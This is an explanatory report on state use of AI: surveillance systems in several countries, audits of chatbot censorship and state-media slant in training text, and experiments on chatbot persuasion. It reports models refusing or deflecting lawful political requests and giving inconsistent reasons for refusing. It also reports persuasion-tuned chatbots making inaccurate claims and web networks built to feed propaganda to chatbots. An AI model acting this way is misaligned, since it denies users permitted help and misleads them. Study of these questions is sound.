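Both studies by Beraja and colleagues use data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The data on Chinese contracts end in 2019, those on Chinese unrest in 2020 and those on export deals in 2021. Facial recognition helps police identify people in a crowd and follow them afterwards. An LLM that reads messages might help police find organisers before a crowd forms. Newer systems could therefore suppress unrest more effectively than these estimates suggest, although the calibration dilemma and self-censorship would still be problems.

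The estimates also provide little evidence about nationwide protest. *AI-tocracy* compares prefectures with one another and adjusts for changes that affect all of China in the same quarter. This is sensible for studying local unrest, but it leaves out moments when people in many cities share a grievance, as in the White Paper protests.

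## Documented cases of AI used to watch citizens and officials

Reports on individual systems can show what a police officer does after the software flags somebody, which comparisons between places with more and less surveillance AI cannot. These reports come from journalists, auditors, courts, leaks and campaign groups. Most of the people who produce them look hardest where they suspect abuse, so their cases are not a representative sample of how governments use AI.

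### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems at ten stages, including procurement, testing and oversight. They chose systems with enough public documents in English and credible evidence of machine learning or similar methods, and they wanted the set to span different kinds of regime. They read procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and press investigations, mostly in July and August 2025.

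They then recorded which features of each system contributed to any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule. Coercive capacity is the executive's power to force or intimidate people. Accountability erosion means weakening or removing oversight, and symbolic safeguards are checks that nobody seriously enforces. Information control includes invasive monitoring and manipulating what people read. Anticipatory repression is coercing people before they have done anything, and boundary control is sorting people, usually minorities, into groups with fewer rights.

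| System | What it does | Characteristics found |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Reads number plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
| Live facial recognition vans, Britain | Compare passers-by with police watchlists | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Checked welfare applications for possible fraud | Boundary control |
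| Lavender, Israel | Recommends military targets in Gaza | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, China | Combines police and other records on people in Xinjiang | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
| Sfera, Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

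The researchers concluded that democracies and autocracies share much the same features. Coercive capacity fits that conclusion, since they found it everywhere except Amsterdam. But Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that information control and anticipatory repression appeared only in China and Russia, and symbolic safeguards only in the United States and Israel. This could be a real difference between regimes, since safeguards can be symbolic only where a government has adopted them. It could also result from comparing very different systems, such as a metro system and a military one.

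Sania and colleagues searched only for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later research, which made it hard for any system to look good. For example, Amsterdam tested its welfare software and scrapped it after finding that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, but they still count it as a case of boundary control.

Lavender is used for targeting in war rather than political control at home, but it is relevant to how well human review works. The Israeli army says its analysts check that each target meets the criteria in international law and its own rules. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing intelligence officers, reported that analysts often spent 20 seconds confirming only that the target was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

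### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live in the north-western region of Xinjiang. The region's police developed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines biometric and medical data, electricity and water use, phone locations, private communications and civilian records such as sales of second-hand cars. Officials can report that somebody has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Several of the connected cameras run software designed to pick out Uyghur faces.

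AI does much of the surveillance but plays little part in the decisions that follow. Sania and colleagues cite investigations which found that simple fixed rules determined whom to detain. A clerk could have applied such rules using paper records, but no number of clerks could have gathered this much information about millions of people.

The evidence for the platform is unusually good because Human Rights Watch obtained the police's mobile app and reverse-engineered it in 2019. That year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists also published leaked official documents. According to one, the platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps. Chinese diplomats called the documents fabricated, and the government has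 described the camps as vocational centres that prevent terrorism.

If the figures are right, officials detained nearly two-thirds of the people flagged by the software, and did so within days. The calibration dilemma evidently did not trouble them much, perhaps because the people they wrongly punished belonged to a minority with little power to hurt the regime. Claims that police also used cameras to read emotions from facial expressions and skin pores are less certain. They rest mainly on an unnamed engineer who told the BBC that he had installed such cameras in police stations.

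Xinjiang also had checkpoints, a greatly enlarged police force and officials who visited families at home. Without the platform, the government might have detained fewer people, or it might have chosen them more crudely. The documents describe only what happened with the platform, so they cannot show which would have happened.

### Face recognition in the Moscow metro

Moscow's authorities presented face recognition in the metro as a convenient way for passengers to pay by looking at a camera. Sfera, the metro's face recognition system, also draws on passport records and other databases held outside the police. In 2021 the city assured users of its online services that it would not share their personal data with the police. The following year, a national law on biometric data exempted intelligence and law enforcement agencies from its restrictions.

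By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them, according to OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group cited by Sania and colleagues. Many past protesters reported that police arrested them shortly before big public holidays, when no protest had begun. These arrests are the study's clearest case of anticipatory repression apart from Xinjiang.

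In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of the journey online and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said officers told him that cameras had recognised his face. A Moscow court fined him for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023. The European court had no official record that the police had used face recognition, and people in Glukhin's position may be unable to prove which tool led the police to them. It accepted that the police had used face recognition, partly because the Russian government did not deny it.

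The 141 known cases are few compared with ordinary policing. OVD-Info recorded more than 19,000 detentions across Russia in 2022 over opposition to the war in Ukraine, and officers made most of them by seizing people in the street. But the known cases are only those that came to light, and face recognition lets police reach people who have already gone home. The risk of being recognised on the way to work for months afterwards may deter people who might otherwise have joined a crowd.

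### Cameras in African cities

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, which the Institute of Development Studies in Britain published in March 2026, covers cameras that recognise faces or number plates in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The institute's summary, carried in Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), puts the 11 countries' spending on this surveillance at $2 billion. The institute calls this a minimum because governments often keep such spending secret, two of the countries had no figures, and the figures for the other nine were incomplete.

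Nigeria spent the most on AI surveillance, $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. *Nigeria leads Africa in $2.1 Billion AI surveillance spending* (Ijeoma, 2026) lists amounts for all nine countries, which add up to about $1.93 billion, a little less than either published total.

The same list also gives camera counts, which suggest that spending is a poor measure of how closely a government watches people. Senegal spent $167 million and has 500 cameras, or about $334,000 per camera. Egypt spent $58 million and has 6,000, or less than $10,000 per camera. Some totals presumably include control rooms and communications networks that others leave out.

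Chinese firms supply most of the equipment, and Chinese state banks often lend the money. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical package, in which a $250 million loan from China's Export-Import Bank might oblige the borrower to buy Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. The bank put up 85% of the money for Nigeria's national police network. Such loans make the systems affordable at first but leave governments dependent on the vendor for repairs and upgrades.

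Chinese dominance may be limited to street cameras. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), an earlier count of digital surveillance contracts in Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia, also found suppliers from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel. It gave yearly spending on a wider range of tools, so comparing it with the newer total would not show whether spending has risen.

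There is less evidence of political abuse than of spending. In *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, the study's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi says that Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify protesters and opposition leaders, and keep monitoring them after protests end. The institute's own summary says only that government critics in Zimbabwe fear the cameras are used against them. In Mozambique, researchers found smart cameras in places where the opposition is strong. This may not be political targeting, since opposition parties often do well in cities, where any government would put its cameras.

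Wakabi also says that activists and journalists have become less willing to attend protests because someone might identify them later. This fits the theory that people respond to the chance of being caught. But he gives no figures, and the people civil society groups hear from are probably more worried than most. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* notes that the Open Society Foundation, which supports human rights campaigns, paid for the study. That is another reason to want named cases, with dates and police records, before treating the pattern of abuse as established in all 11 countries.

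### Number plates and immigration enforcement in the United States

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Sania and colleagues report that its network covers more than 6,000 American cities and connects to national databases, including the FBI's register of wanted people and stolen property. Many such police databases contain errors or old entries, so police may stop a driver over a warrant that no longer exists.

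No one fully controls Flock's camera network. The company runs it, but the police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations that buy the cameras own the recordings. Private customers get no legal training, and Flock cannot reliably detect misuse by its users. Sania and colleagues argue that this makes the network harder to regulate than a central system. If a council cancels its contract, for instance, the cameras in the next town or outside a shopping centre stay in use.

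Some US states forbid their police to help federal immigration agents find people to deport, but an officer can run a search for them as a favour. In June 2025 the news organisation CalMatters reported that police in California were illegally sharing number-plate data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, and with the Border Patrol. ICE is also buying its own software. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help choose people for deportation and track whether they leave. Bernard mentions growing scrutiny of such tools. The contract and the searches are on record, but it isn't known how many people ICE deported because of them.

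In May 2025 the website 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his deputies were looking for a missing person because her family feared for her safety. But records released later showed that the deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

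Reporters could find this case because Flock's users must log a reason for each search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches made between December 2024 and October 2025. It found hundreds of protest-related searches by more than 50 agencies. These made up less than one in 10,000 of all the searches, which suggests that watching protesters is a very small part of what police do with the network. But the true number could be much higher, since officers often entered a reason as vague as "investigation". Even one search may be enough to find a protest's organiser. The logs also give a total to compare the abuses with, which is missing in almost every other case.

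### British police vans and the case for using AI

Thirteen British police forces use vans with facial recognition cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for. Sania and colleagues object mainly to how much the police decide for themselves. Researchers from the University of Essex, who observed trials by London's Metropolitan Police, found that officers had wide freedom to judge when using the technology was proportionate, and that procedures varied between deployments. Britain has no specific law on the technology, only a patchwork of guidance. The evidence concerns weak oversight more than abuse, and it does not establish that the police have used the vans for political ends.

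Early versions of live facial recognition were inaccurate. When South Wales Police scanned crowds around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the system wrongly matched more than 2,000 people with possible criminals. The technology has improved a great deal since. The Metropolitan Police say they scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and had 10 false alerts.

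These are the force's own figures, but they are the best evidence for the governments' side. One false alert per 300,000 faces is far better than the one in 1,000 assumed for the strict system in the earlier example of opposition organisers. But recognising known faces is much easier than predicting who will organise a protest, so the figures don't resolve the calibration dilemma. They show that a government which already knows its opponents' names could put them on the list and find them in a crowd with very few mistakes.

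Arrests also don't show whether crime fell, or whether the police would have caught the same people anyway. Ordinary closed-circuit cameras have been studied for longer. In 2019, Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with areas without. The effect was strongest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. Smart cameras might do better because they can identify a suspect without anyone watching the footage, but this would need to be tested separately.

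African governments usually justify the cameras as a way to fight crime and terrorism. The Institute of Development Studies found "no compelling evidence" that the cameras had reduced either, and Ijeoma reports that court records rarely show a conviction based on the footage. The Observer (Uganda) cites a report that crime in Kenya rose after Huawei installed 2,000 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa. This is weak evidence against the cameras, because crime might have risen further without them, and more cameras may lead police to record more of it. Nobody seems to have made the comparison that would settle the question, though it is reasonable to expect one from governments that spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

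The evidence that facial recognition helps find missing people is similarly mixed. In 2018 police in Delhi said a trial of the technology had identified nearly 3,000 missing children in four days. Later that year they told the city's High Court that the software was only about 2% accurate. These statements could both be true if the trial compared very large numbers of photographs and people checked the results, but the first figure alone makes the software seem much better than it was. Amsterdam dropped its welfare fraud system partly because it performed worse than the existing method.

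These purposes are real, since police everywhere look for killers and lost children, but the same cameras can find a protester as easily as a murderer. The Moscow metro's payment system and the Texas search suggest that collecting data for a good reason does little to limit how officials later use it.

### Watching the state's own staff

Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants' partial autonomy helps democracies survive abuses of power, because it lets them delay, leak or refuse orders. They have this autonomy because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do, but AI is making them easier to observe. States are collecting more data on their employees, and software can merge records from separate systems, so an illiberal leader can find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa wants governments to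 update the laws that protect civil servants in response.

Error rates suggest that the surveillance of officials deserves at least as much attention as the surveillance of citizens. Most people flagged as protest organisers are flagged wrongly because organisers are rare, but officials who dislike the government may be common. Suppose that 1,000 of a ministry's 10,000 employees would resist an illegal order, and that the loose system from the earlier example screens all 10,000, catching 95% of the resisters and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 resisters and 90 loyal employees. More than nine in ten flags would be right, so a minister could dismiss everyone flagged while losing few loyal employees.

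This probably overstates how well the software works, since employees may censor themselves as citizens do, and people may not know whether they would resist an illegal order until they receive one. Still, an employer already holds its employees' messages, door records and files, so software could help a leader remove those likely to refuse an order before giving it.

Some people will welcome the loss of bureaucratic autonomy, because officials can use it to obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, or to hide bribes. China built software called Zero Trust to catch corrupt officials. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it had searched more than 150 government databases in 30 counties and cities for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers, and had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012. Several local governments had switched it off, apparently because it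 made officials uncomfortable. The case supports Nagawa's point that merging records exposes what officials do. It also shows that officials may be powerful enough to get rid of the software, at least when they run the offices that use it.

The best-known American claim is disputed. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was introducing AI to monitor employees, including for language hostile to Musk or the president. Reuters cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The agency said it was considering AI to make its administration more efficient, but denied using it in personnel decisions made with Musk's team. That denial does not rule out scanning messages for some other purpose.

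The report is therefore evidence of what managers heard, which is weaker than evidence that a working system existed. But any staff who believed the warning had a reason to be careful about what they wrote to colleagues, whether or not the software existed.

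## Tests of what chatbots and automated moderation censor or repeat for states

A government can also influence what chatbots tell people about a protest or a president. Researchers test for this by comparing answers across models or across versions of the same question.

### Where a state can intervene

A state can influence a chatbot's answers through its training text, its later training or the filters around it. Later training and filters require the developer's cooperation, but slanting the training text does not. If state newspapers fill the web and censors delete whatever contradicts them, any company that collects web pages will pick up the slant. When Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen for *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a content filter returned an error code instead of an answer.

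Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computer without the developer's filters. If the copy answers a question that the developer's website blocks, a filter or a hidden instruction is responsible. If the copy refuses too, the restriction is in the weights, so it comes with every copy.

This comparison works only if both versions are the same model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few outright refusals from the full DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, through its developer's official API. Another audit had found far more in smaller models trained on R1's output. Those smaller models may have been stricter themselves, so the difference is poor evidence about filters.

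R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. On sensitive questions, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act, the reasoning contained material that the answer left out. The model had evidently learned this material, so gaps in its training text could not explain the omissions.

Asking a model the same question in several languages helps to detect the influence of training text, because a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. NIST, the American government's standards agency, tested a Chinese model this way. Its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The gap doesn't prove that training text is the cause, since a developer could also train a model to be more careful in Chinese. CAISI, the NIST centre that ran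 the test, also isn't neutral. One of its earlier reports called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS,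 a Central European institute that studies Asia.

The state leaves the details to the companies and then checks their work. From April to July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to its own account, which Pan and Xu quote, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources of training text and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. The regulator also said that other companies, including 360, improved the filters that recognise and block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

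### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

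Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the foreign models' range, and an invented biography can result from a lack of information as easily as from censorship.

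Chinese models may also have refused more often because their developers had less money or different customers. But the gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the questions' political content mattered. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model whose tested version predates the rules, refused least. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown the cause.

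Three of their four Chinese models dated from 2023. Liu and colleagues tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English-language requests that each group of models refused.

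| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 37% | 22% | 22% |

General caution can't explain these differences, because only the setting changed. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user with the same petition in China to official channels. Such tests are better evidence than a simple comparison of Chinese and American models. Liu and colleagues made that kind of comparison with harmful requests, but the result was inconclusive. The Chinese models refused political requests disproportionately, by 18 percentage points, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance, and it disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

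The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They were prone to refusing even requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media also focused on organising, deleting posts that might bring people together while tolerating much criticism. The chatbots were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised the government. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the four models simply to classify such requests, three correctly labelled 95% as involving no organising.

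Liu and colleagues argue that a ruler loses useful information when a model refuses ordinary criticism. The loss may be small, because the company can still record the refused request and pass it on.

In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and abroad was 42 points smaller, but deflections made up 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. In these answers, the models recommended official channels or qualified their advice so heavily that it was little help. An audit that counts only refusals would miss them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in Chinese models that interpret images. This approach suits informational autocrats, whose methods work best when people don't notice them.

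### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese propaganda in the text that models learn from. They started with about 730,000 articles that the authorities had either scripted for newspapers or approved for an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by excluding those sites.

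Commercial developers keep their training text secret, but GPT and Claude models could complete some distinctive phrases from the state articles, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it described China as a democracy. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so, which suggests that scripted news does not account for all of the slant.

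Nine research assistants then compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose each version about equally often. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders. Where the media were less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government when answering in the country's own language.

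This last result is only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons other than propaganda. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence that state text can cause a slant, but it used a small model and a high concentration of state text. A commercial model trained on a vast mixture of text may respond differently.

State media may matter more in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

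### Websites aimed at chatbots

A government could also put propaganda online specifically for models to collect. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) describes the Pravda network as about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called the tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), the group described influencing chatbots only as the network's potential intent.

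NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers and debunked them in 48.22%, according to infoDOCKET (2025). The rate of repetition was much lower in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, for which Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

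The two tests used different questions, and Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, points out that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested were more likely to draw on pro-Kremlin sites when few others had covered a subject. That would explain how propaganda could be rare in most answers but common in answers about an obscure invented story. Good reporting on a subject may therefore protect chatbot users. Neither result shows that the network has changed what models learn in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can find a propaganda site while preparing an answer.

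### Whether political limits travel with a model

Countries that can't build their own models may import the restrictions in foreign ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models on questions about political figures and found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian. Some refusals may only mean that a model didn't recognise a name. In June 2026 a deputy chairman of Sberbank, the Russian state bank behind GigaChat, told Reuters that the bank was offering developing countries models that took "local values" into account. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* doubts that Russia will succeed, partly because its models lag behind American and Chinese ones.

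Chinese models are more likely to spread, because developers often publish their weights. But companies that build on them don't necessarily keep the censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a test by the American company CTGT, which trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that there was. CTGT found no inherited censorship across 152 pairs of prompts. But it tested only one pair of models, and it has an interest in the result because it sells models made this way. A company that runs the Chinese model directly would still get any restrictions in the weights.

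### Software that censors and monitors posts

There is less evidence on how governments use LLMs to police what people write. In an account of its 2025 campaign, the Chinese regulator confirms that companies use AI to block political content, but gives no figures on how much they block or how accurately.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that a researcher had found an unsecured database containing 133,000 pieces of Chinese text and instructions for an LLM to flag sensitive material, including content about Taiwan, military affairs, corruption and labour disputes. The database referred to "public opinion work", a term for propaganda and censorship, but nobody has established who built it or whether a working censorship system used it.

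Developers see some of this activity when customers ask for help. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media. The users claimed the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thought the tool probably ran on other companies' models. Such disclosures show that people are trying to build these tools, but a developer can't see what a government runs on its own computers.

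### American and European models

American models also refuse more political requests about some countries than others. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American. Testers in Australia asked for protest flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that don't. According to Fortune (2026), the first group was China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, and the second included the United States, Britain and Japan. PBS (2026) reported that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China.

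This agrees with Liu and colleagues' test, in which American models refused 23% of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. The reasons models gave for refusing are unreliable. Many answers mentioned danger, and a model might decline because a protester in Saudi Arabia risks prison, but some models claimed to have a policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Trump. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, and its test used only a few prompts.

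Pan and Xu define censorship as restrictions that a government requires. Nobody has shown that any government required these refusals by American chatbots, so they may not be censorship by that definition, but they still prevent a Thai exile from getting a flyer against the king from these chatbots.

Developers also slant models on their own initiative. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In Europe, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training text, citing a Latvian media regulator that restricts access to such sites. A government's decisions therefore helped shape what the model learned, but the developers chose to apply them and disclosed doing so.

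The American government is also pressing developers. In July 2026 the FTC, the country's consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on whether a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its AI models towards an ideological goal (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The agency also argued that federal law may override a Colorado law that, in its view, would make companies alter their models' output for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the agency's concern speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured.

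The proposal targets undisclosed steering. It is much milder than China's rules because it does not require companies to seek approval before launch or require models to praise the government. But an agency that can punish "ideologically motivated distortions" has to decide which answers are distorted, and a company that fears an investigation may adjust its model in advance.

### Who asks, and what they believe afterwards

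Auditors choose the questions, so a 60% refusal rate on 145 questions about Chinese politics doesn't measure how often users encounter refusals. Many users may never ask about politics. Waight and colleagues repeated their comparison of languages with 822 real prompts from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same slant. These prompts show that some people ask such questions, but not how common that is, particularly in China, which blocks ChatGPT.

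Pan and Xu suggest that well-informed people may ask sensitive questions mainly to test the system, while less informed people have more to lose from a refusal or a false answer. Less informed people may also run into censorship by accident. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

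None of these audits measured what readers came to believe. The research assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers chose the more favourable of each pair, so their choices do not show how large the difference was or whether it would influence an ordinary user.

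## Experiments on how far chatbots change political views and actions

Most experiments on whether chatbots change what people believe follow the same steps. Volunteers rate how far they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to talk with a chatbot that argues for one side or to do something else, such as chatting with an AI about a nonpolitical subject. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups.

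Researchers choose at random who hears the arguments, so any clear difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. But a rise of 10 points on the scale does not mean that 10% of people changed sides, because everyone might have moved from 20 to 30 and still disagreed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two exchanges and still get paid.

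Talking with a chatbot changed people's views more than reading what it had written. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their experiments were smaller and may have missed a difference of this size.

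Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had changed the later training that shapes how the model answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, in two ways. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no detectable difference. The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that predicted how far each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the two open models' average effect of 7.3 points. The smaller of them, Llama 3.1 8B, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.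 Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

The chatbot's instructions mattered about as much. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple instruction: presenting the argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and swaps personal stories.

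Giving the chatbots personal information made them only very slightly more persuasive. Some models received a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, gender and party. This information added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. A government's surveillance files might therefore do little to improve its propaganda, although the chatbots in these experiments had no private messages or location records. All the chatbots could also respond to what people typed, so the small gain measures only the value of knowing about people in advance.

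### Many claims, some of them false

The most persuasive chatbots made many checkable claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. However, they didn't vary the number of claims directly, and a chatbot that makes more claims may also argue better in other ways.

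Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims using an LLM that could search the web, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But what made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, but that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

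The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may also be avoidable, since training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

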